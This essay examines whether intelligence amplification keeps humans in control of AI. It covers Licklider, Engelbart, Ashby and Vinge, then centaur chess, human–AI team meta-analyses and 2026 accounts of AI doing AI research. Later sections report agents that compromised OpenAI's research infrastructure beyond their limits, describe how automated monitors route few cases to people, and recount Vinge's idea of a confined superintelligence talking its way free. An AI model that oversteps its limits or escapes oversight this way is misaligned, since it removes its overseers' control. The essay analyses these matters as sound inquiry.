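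At 9 percent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. In Yudkowsky's series, a *k* of 0.6 means the gains approach a limit. In the economists' model, the same product means algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year unless people or chips are added from outside. If the product is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, and if it is above 1, the percentage increases.

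The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers had very probably overstated their gain, and a real gain of less than fourfold would put the estimate further below the threshold. But they also cited an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

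An average over 16 points also may not show a recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Both companies reported these figures about themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that AI was speeding up the company's work but that no AI could yet design and develop its successor by itself. Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 5 also refers to a threshold for concern about "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

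These tools do some of the work that Engelbart's left to people. Cut and paste can't find an argument, but a model that chooses the next experiment does part of the thinking that Yudkowsky considered out of reach. This doesn't require rewiring the researcher's brain, and it may not make the researcher any better at thinking.

The tools may still not help with some of the work, just as a better typewriter doesn't help a writer think of something to say. Cunningham and colleagues considered a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI improves. If both use the same amount of computing at first, eliminating the computing used by one only halves the total. Progress then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other.

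AI companies still depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and building sites. New algorithms may need more computing to test and train, so better ideas alone may not be enough. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

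## The argument that amplification keeps humans in charge

In July 2010 Vernor Vinge told a conference on applications of artificial intelligence that many singularity enthusiasts saw intelligence amplification as "a safe and comforting path". They hoped that people who were becoming smarter themselves could follow events, as people had in earlier technological revolutions. Vinge (2010) also paraphrased the science-fiction writer David Brin, who had imagined the computer as an extra layer of cortex. The computer would supply processing power, which engineers could keep increasing, while the organic part of the mind would supply what people had always been good at, "desire, setting goals and aims".

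Vinge didn't name any of the enthusiasts, and Brin may have stated his view more carefully than a short paraphrase can. But their hope depends on an argument whose parts had been published by 1962.

### The argument and its sources

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a close partnership between a person and a computer, the person supplies the goals and the judgement.
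2. The computer supplies the capacity, such as speed, memory and calculation.
3. The partnership keeps this division of labour as the computer's capacity grows.
4. Therefore, however powerful the partnership becomes, its power stays under human direction.

The claims about goals and capacity describe a partnership at a particular moment, and anyone who has used a spreadsheet could confirm them. Most of the dispute is about the prediction that the division will last.

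| Writer | Does the person supply goals and judgement? | Does the machine supply capacity? | Does the division last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby, 1956 | Goals only, before the machine starts | Yes, including most of the choosing | He does not discuss it |
| Licklider, 1960 | Yes, "at least in the early years" | Yes | No |
| Engelbart, 1962 | Yes | Yes | He assumes so |
| Brin, in Vinge's paraphrase | Yes, goals and desires | Yes, with room to grow | He implies so |

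Licklider expected the partnership between humans and computers to be temporary, and Karpathy reads him the same way. Anyone who cites Licklider to argue that humans will stay in control therefore needs another source for the claim that the partnership will last.

Licklider gave one reason to keep a person at hand. He pointed out that very unlikely situations, taken together, are often too probable to neglect, and that dealing with them was one of a human operator's most important jobs. For example, if a system faces a thousand independent surprises, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is nearly 10 percent. But a person can be kept in reserve for emergencies without directing anything.

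Engelbart assumed a human user throughout his 1962 report. He wrote that understanding and solving problems are "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will", and that the whole system works towards the human's goals. He called it "our assumption" that the person makes the key decision. He seems to have thought this too obvious to need an argument, and his definition of augmentation already excluded any system that worked without a person. The definition describes what Engelbart wanted to build, but others could still use the same parts to build something else.

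One of Engelbart's examples makes the assumption look natural. He imagined an architect designing a building for a steep hillside on a screen three feet wide, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect chooses the site of the excavation, the thickness of the walls and the fittings in each room. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He gives it a list of the future occupants and their daily routines, and it shows him where they will get in one another's way.

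The architect in Engelbart's scene asks every question, so he is in charge. But a computer "clerk" that noticed the glare without being asked would be more useful, and one that also moved the window would save him still more time. He could have a good reason to hand over each choice, and Engelbart did not say where he should stop. In 2000, Engelbart said that directing software agents would take more sophisticated thinkers. This comes closer to a condition for lasting control, but it makes human direction depend on how fast people learn.

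### Direction from outside

People direct Ashby's intelligence amplifier only by setting its goal in advance. It then searches "without further reference to the designer", as Ashby put it in the paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, defines the process as one that selects better than the intelligence controlling it could. On this definition, the party in control is always less capable than the process. Ashby saw nothing strange in that, and gave the example of company directors who choose staff indirectly by appointing a personnel manager.

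Ashby's comparison with physical power best supports the claim that the division of labour can last. His workman controls machines ten thousand times as strong as he is, and nobody thinks he loses control because of their strength. If intelligence works the same way, a computer could become far more capable than its user and still do what the user wants.

The comparison with a crane operator, who doesn't need to be strong to see where the load has gone, works well for answers that are easier to check than to find. Anyone can check a plumber's number, for example, by ringing it and asking whether they've reached a plumber. An economic plan is harder to check, because its faults may take years to appear and the person judging it may need to understand it about as well as its author did.

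A goal set in advance also controls only the outcomes it specifies. Ashby's imaginary planner asks for limits on unemployment and violent crime and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A government could meet all three conditions by sending the unemployed to labour camps and paying their families. The directors who appointed the personnel manager could notice that he was hiring badly and dismiss him. Ashby's designer would need a similar way to step in, which the basic design does not include.

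### The machine grows and the person does not

Vinge thought the human half of any partnership would soon reach its limits. In his 2010 talk, he said that however well the network connected people, there were only a few billion of them, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". He said biological life had its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had discussed the same imbalance on the Extropian mailing list. Hal Finney expected the total processing power of computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades if existing trends continued. He then imagined computers with thousands, millions and eventually billions of times humanity's processing power. At a thousand to one, people would do about 0.1 percent of the processing.

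Ashby's workman shows that a person can do a small share of the processing and still have a large share of the control. The difference in speed is a more serious problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He was arguing against locking up a superhuman machine, but a person and a computer in partnership could differ in speed just as much. At a million to one, a user who takes one second to approve a step keeps the computer waiting for the equivalent of eleven and a half days. To avoid such delays, the user would have to approve very large steps and rely on the computer's description of them.

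Vinge himself suggested an answer in 1998, when he replied to critics of his essay. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no more intelligent than a person. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, and people already rely on unconscious processes for much of their creativity. A superhuman might therefore resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. An "apex agent" at the top would make decisions from what the lower levels sent up. This agent might not seem much deeper than a human, although the whole organisation would be far more competent than one. Vinge's description suggests that a human could hold this position, though he did not say that one would.

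Damien Sullivan, a participant in the Extropian discussion, thought that people already held such positions. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Yet the chief executive of a company that builds such products makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing", and the consequences are more complex than any one mind could plan.

Companies do show that a person can direct something more capable than himself. They also show how his direction can fail. Sullivan mentioned a smart chief executive who gets the wrong data. An executive whose staff show him two plans, one of them plainly foolish, decides only in a formal sense. He has some protection, because his employees think about as fast as he does and an auditor or a rival can explain what they left out. A person whose computer thinks a million times faster than he does would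 need other computers to check it, and he would have to decide which computer to trust.

"Direction" can mean that people go on giving instructions or that their instructions go on determining what happens, and the argument needs both. Vinge described a case in which people would give orders without being in charge. One of his most extravagant hopes for the singularity was that superhuman beings would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

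### Dropping the human component

In *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) proposed a partnership in which the human would provide "creative direction". But the combined system would rapidly improve its computer part, and it "may choose to decouple from its human component".

Clemmensen's reason for including a human also suggests why the human might later become unnecessary. In a message three days later, he put the chance that the first superintelligence would have no human part at near zero, because he thought pure AI was harder to achieve than a collaboration. The human was there to do what the software could not, so each improvement in the software would leave the human less to do, and Clemmensen expected the improvements to come almost instantly. He compared the computing power on the Internet to a liquid cooled below its freezing point, and the missing software to the seed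 crystal that makes the liquid solidify at once.

A defender of the argument can reply that if all of the computer's goals come from the person, the partnership will end only if the person wants it to. To leave against the person's will, the computer would already have to be acting on other goals. Growth in capacity alone does not give it any, so Clemmensen needs a further assumption about where such goals would come from.

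This is a good reply to the worry that the computer separates from its human partner, but the person may also give up his position voluntarily. He might let the system act while he sleeps, then while he is on holiday, and find that it did well both times. Or, like Ashby's designer, he might give the computer a goal to pursue until it succeeds. Clemmensen did not argue that decoupling was likely, but he thought humans could not analyze any decision a superintelligence made. If he was right, nobody can show that decoupling is unlikely either, though the safety argument needs a reason to rule it out.

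One possible reason is that the machines will always need people. Vinge doubted this in 1998, when he replied to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. He was more hopeful in 2010, when he said that machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with biological life. Even if they did, he thought they should welcome ordinary humans staying around, because disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup". Vinge's argument resembles Licklider's case for an operator who handles unlikely events. It gives machines a reason to keep people alive and well, but a backup normally takes charge only after everything else has failed.

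Competition could also push people out of the system. In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought that strict rules built into a superhuman machine to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous versions. A requirement to wait for a person's approval is such a rule. Where speed decides who wins, as it might in trading or war, a partnership that waits will tend to lose to one that doesn't. The pressure may be weaker where mistakes are very expensive, because customers there may prefer the slower system. But Vinge thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

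### Which humans, and how fast

Even if the division of labour lasts, so that humans direct the resulting power, the argument does not establish which humans would do so. Clemmensen thought one person was enough to start a superintelligence, and that it might take over the world before anybody could start a second. Humans would then still be in charge, at least until the system dropped its human part, but nearly everyone would have lost control of events.

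Vinge had seen this problem in 1993. He wrote that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches to the singularity by discussing intelligence amplification, but he ended up sure only that people should consider such projects and that the projects might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge also noticed that his proposed teamwork software could go wrong in politics by enforcing the power of whoever made the rules.

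In 2010 Vinge saw the danger in human nature generally. He did not think abrupt, extreme amplification would be especially safe, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". He had argued in his earlier essay that millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, even in a modern economy where the losers can copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. His 2010 point about human nature is compatible with the one he made about the elite seventeen years before, since a sudden gain would probably reach a few people first, and they would be as combative as anyone else. On this view humans will be in charge, and the worry is how they will behave.

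Vinge's answer was that amplification could also happen gradually. How much this helps depends on how large an advantage the leaders gain by being first. Suppose one group is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the group is about 19 percent more capable than its rivals, who can probably still restrain it. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Robin Hanson thought something like the slower rate was plausible. In the 1998 discussion, he granted Finney's assumption that computing power would dominate the economy, and estimated that existing growth rates would then mean a doubling about every two years.

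Vinge agreed that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one, but he expected a very fast one. In the mailing-list discussion he accepted that amplification might be slow to develop, but added that it might be explosive once it happened and could emerge from research that did not seem relevant. If so, several decades of slow progress would be poor evidence that the next few years would also be slow.

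Gradual progress might also be uneven. Finney described a possible "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and others try to hold society together. Vinge thought that differences like those between rich and poor countries might appear within a single city, perhaps from one block to the next.

His grimmest example was an arms race. He imagined two countries with military programmes to create superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. As they spied on each other with improving technology, the race would shorten to a few final hours in which both sides took very big risks. People could be giving the orders on both sides throughout such a race, which he thought might cause human extinction.

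Gradual gains give societies time to pass laws and spread the benefits, which helps to prevent a small elite from taking over. But they also weaken the argument by letting people hand over their judgement in steps too small to notice. Someone who had to surrender control all at once might refuse, but Engelbart's architect could approve the clerk's suggestions for ten years before realising that he no longer made any of his own.

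Amplified people would also have to deal with machines that had no human partner, and even a perfectly obedient amplifier would give its user no authority over somebody else's AI. Besides AI, Vinge's 2010 talk described "Digital Gaia", in which sensors and processors would be embedded in almost everything, as a route to the singularity. He said that enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on the human-centred possibilities, and he asked what would happen if most or all of the routes succeeded. His answer fell well short of promising human control. He said that people and their first enhancements had the advantage of being there already, and that they could keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them".

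### Augmentation and AI as opposed camps

Choosing amplification might seem to avoid the risks of AI altogether, especially to readers of histories that present the two as rivals. The Computer History Museum's essay on Engelbart puts his vision "in stark contrast" to that of his contemporaries in AI, and describes their early split as still affecting computing. John Markoff and Thierry Bardini, who both wrote about Engelbart's group, are often associated with the same contrast.

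The contrast fairly describes what Engelbart and AI researchers such as John McCarthy each thought worth building, but it is harder to sort the researchers into two separate camps. Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, which McCarthy edited with Claude Shannon, according to the bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. Licklider funded both kinds of research and seems to have counted himself among the enthusiasts for AI. Bardini himself reads Licklider as expecting machine thinking to become independent of human direction, as a stage in evolution.

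The later writers did not see themselves as opponents of AI either. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he was not asking anyone to ignore AI research or give it less money. In 2010 he told an audience of people who worked on AI that they would probably achieve everything its optimists had hoped for. Clemmensen had stopped using the term "AI" by 1998. He complained that his correspondent Paul Hughes was assuming "a polarization between humans and AIs".

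Engelbart and the AI researchers had different goals, but their methods overlapped, which weakens the case for amplification as a safe alternative to AI. Vinge expected work on AI to have applications in amplification "and vice versa". A routine that calculates the glare from an architect's window gives the same answer whether an architect or another program runs it. Anyone who improves it for architects also improves a part that someone else could use in a system that designs buildings without them.

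## What measurements of human–computer teams show

Supporters of amplification often claim both that a person and a computer together do better than either would alone and that the person goes on directing the work. Either claim could be true without the other. A team could win every contest even if the person only approved the computer's choices, and a person could direct a team that performs worse than the computer would alone. Researchers have often measured how well teams perform, but they have much less evidence about who directs them.

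### Advanced chess at León

In 1993 Vinge suggested allowing human–computer teams in chess tournaments. Five years later Garry Kasparov, the leading player of the time, tried something similar in León, Spain. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he described the aim as the highest level of chess ever played, with people and machines as partners instead of opponents.

Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in June 1998, each with a computer to consult. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. Both programs provided several analysis engines and a database of a million games. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Hartston (1998) called the match "rather pointless". Each player won two games and the other two were drawn. Kasparov then won a five-minute play-off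 without computers.

That spring Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at quickplay, as Hartston reported in May. At León, the computers may have reduced Kasparov's advantage by catching Topalov's tactical mistakes, but the two matches were short and their conditions differed. Players with computers were not always evenly matched. A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the same kind of match, The Independent reported. Every player at León had a computer and no computer played alone, so neither match there could show whether a team was better than a machine.

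### The freestyle tournaments

From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any kind of help. People and programs could enter separately or together, in teams known as "centaurs".

On 15 June 2005, with four entrants left in the first Freestyle tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament four days later. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their US ratings as 1685 and 1398. Using three ordinary computers and four chess programs, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated above 2600 by 2½–1½. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special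 chess hardware, had gone out before the quarter-finals.

Chess ratings predict that a player rated *d* points below an opponent will average 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. Some of the grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above the amateurs. Without computers, the amateurs could have expected about one point in 300 games against those grandmasters.

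Collins explains in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov concluded a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better process. This fits Engelbart's view that methods and training matter as much as equipment. However, the final lasted only four games, and the amateurs may also have gained partly from comparing the programs' suggestions, which another program could have done for them.

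A machine playing alone did better in 2007. The sixth tournament had 112 participants, and a 32-processor computer named Mission Control won the main stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that it came only sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an International Master.

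Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight tournaments, although chess programs were already stronger than any human. The best teams of those years therefore seem to have outperformed both people and machines. But a tournament winner is the best of a large field, so these victories do not show how much an average team gained.

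### The human contribution as engines improved

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares the quality of moves in the two kinds of play. Regan used Stockfish 4, a chess program released in 2013, to analyse 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, but on the average size of their errors they did slightly worse than their share of the sample would predict.

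The two measures may differ because a team that consults several programs is more likely to find the move a later program prefers, but a few poor moves can raise its average error. Conditions were also unequal, since many of the best computer performances came from a series of matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle games allowed. Regan's figures make it doubtful that freestyle teams as a group played much better than the best programs of their day.

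Shoresh and Loewenstein used a simulation to study what happens when one partner becomes stronger than the other. They paired two chess networks, Maia, which had learned to imitate human players and had a rating of about 1900, and Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" decided between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

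| Player or team | Points scored |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess program, at its best setting | 50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on the team's own results | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent | 80% |

The strong program would have scored about 94 percent if it had chosen its own moves, but it was a worse manager than a network that nobody had taught the rules of chess. That network did pick up some knowledge of the game during its training. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that an expert may choose a move that is good only if an expert plays the rest of the game.

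They then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three stronger versions in turn. Both realistic managers still made the team better than Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The team still benefited under the oracle, so some of Maia's moves were still useful, but neither realistic manager could pick them out without the oracle's unfair information about the opponent. No people took part, and a real player might be better than Maia at judging when to overrule a machine.

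Collins quotes Kasparov calling the period in which people and machines compete at chess "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". Human–computer teams, known as centaurs, stayed competitive longer than unaided people. Kasparov lost his match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, while centaurs were still winning in 2008.

Chess is less useful as evidence about direction. The human in a centaur made the final decision on each move, but the rules of chess set the goal.

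### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, in *Nature Human Behaviour*) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 results, about 85 percent of them from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of answers.

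Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

On average, human–AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen team would outscore the better of the two working alone about 44 percent of the time.

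The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the team performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated the difference with two tasks that one group of researchers had set in the same way.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
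| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 95 percent of the time on birds and 88 percent on reviews. A team could therefore have done better than either partner on both tasks. People achieved most of that gain on birds, but on reviews they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. The managers in the chess simulation had a similar difficulty.

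Teams did better at creation tasks, such as producing text or images, than at decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. On creation tasks, they outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by an estimated 0.19, but this estimate rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues thought creative work might suit teams because it combines insight with filling in routine details. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its reasons, made no significant difference.

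### Results for generative AI

Few of those experiments used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, built AI agents to find and analyse experiments that did. The agents screened 15,495 records and extracted 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. All the results compared people with and without AI, but only 171, from 54 experiments, also included the AI working alone.

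| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the comparison with the better of the two | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that generative AI has made teams worse relative to the better partner. When the researchers removed eight unusual experiments, the second estimate shrank to −0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. The agents could also have made mistakes. An auditing agent from a different family of models agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions it checked and 83 percent of the decisions made after reading full papers. It found no wrong averages or sample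 sizes in another 30 papers.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is closer to what Licklider proposed than most of the earlier decision experiments, in which the person and the AI each made a complete decision and the person usually chose between them. But the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they present the pattern as something to test in new experiments.

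Both analyses contradict the claim that a person and a computer working together generally outperform either alone, at least for the teams that researchers have tested. They support the weaker claim that computers help people do better. That is enough for someone who has to keep a person involved for legal or ethical reasons. It was also enough for Licklider and Engelbart, since neither had a computer that could do the whole job.

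### Who directs AI research

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision. This is poor evidence that people will stay in charge, because the experimenters gave them that role. When the AI was stronger than the person, this arrangement reduced accuracy or quality. An organisation that cared only about results would then have had a reason to remove the person, which Vinge expected competition to encourage.

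Records of everyday use come closer to showing how much people choose to delegate. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that 52 percent of work on Anthropic's Claude website was "augmentation", in which people worked on a task with the AI instead of handing it over. The share had been 57 percent a year earlier. A later news report on Webull described research in which people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude. The researchers also found that users varied in how much they understood or learned from Claude's answers, so some may have been directing work they could not judge.

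AI companies' own research is a harder test because their staff use the most capable models and understand them better than most users do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

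Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic found no work at level 5. Humans had some role in every task, but for about a quarter of the work they only gave a general instruction and supervised.

Much of the supervision is also automatic. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring program checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People can set the rules for such a system and examine the worst cases, but they see very little of what the agents do, so their control depends on how well the monitors select cases for human review.

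OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, describes a division of labour much like Licklider's. The company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

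OpenAI supported its claim about direction with two measurements. It sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. It also found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The amount of text is a weak guide to who makes decisions, because a decision may take one sentence. Even agents that write no plans can influence which experiment a researcher tries next by analysing earlier ones. The intervention figure is more direct evidence that agents needed help, though an intervention might be anything from a small correction to a new direction, and the remaining tasks succeeded without one.

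On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It later restored the service with more restrictions. The agents had acted outside the limits people set for them, though people could still stop the work. Setting the agents' priorities had not been enough to control how they pursued them.

Both companies reported these figures about themselves. They want to show investors that their models are useful and governments that people remain in control, and a high share of supervised AI work supports both claims. Anthropic compiled its index from internal messages and documents that outsiders cannot examine, and OpenAI called its measurements preliminary. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

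Even accurate figures would describe only how people and AI divided the work in one summer. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more while people keep control of direction. It also reported that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company could relieve the bottleneck by reviewing less code or by having AI do more of the reviewing, and either would reduce people's part in the work.

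### Short experiments and Licklider's interim

Licklider expected an interim in which people and computers together would think better than computers alone. An experiment can test whether that interim has ended for a particular task and machine. It had ended for the hotel reviews, since the AI did better without human help. It had not ended for the bird images, which people and the AI classified better together than the AI did alone.

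Nobody can work out how long the interim will last by combining such results, because each experiment tests one generation of machines. A better model might reverse the bird result, and better training or a better division of labour might reverse the review result. The 2026 analysis does not estimate how working with AI affects people's learning or their ability to keep their skills. Short experiments also leave out the long practice that Engelbart thought people needed.

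The experiments also leave out much of the work Licklider cared about. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems, but a researcher who compares a person, an AI and a team has to give all three the same problem. The 2024 analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI could do only with the other's help, because there was no solo score to compare. A fairer test of the interim he predicted would let experienced teams choose their own problems and upgrade their computers over several years, and would record whether a person or a computer suggested each problem.
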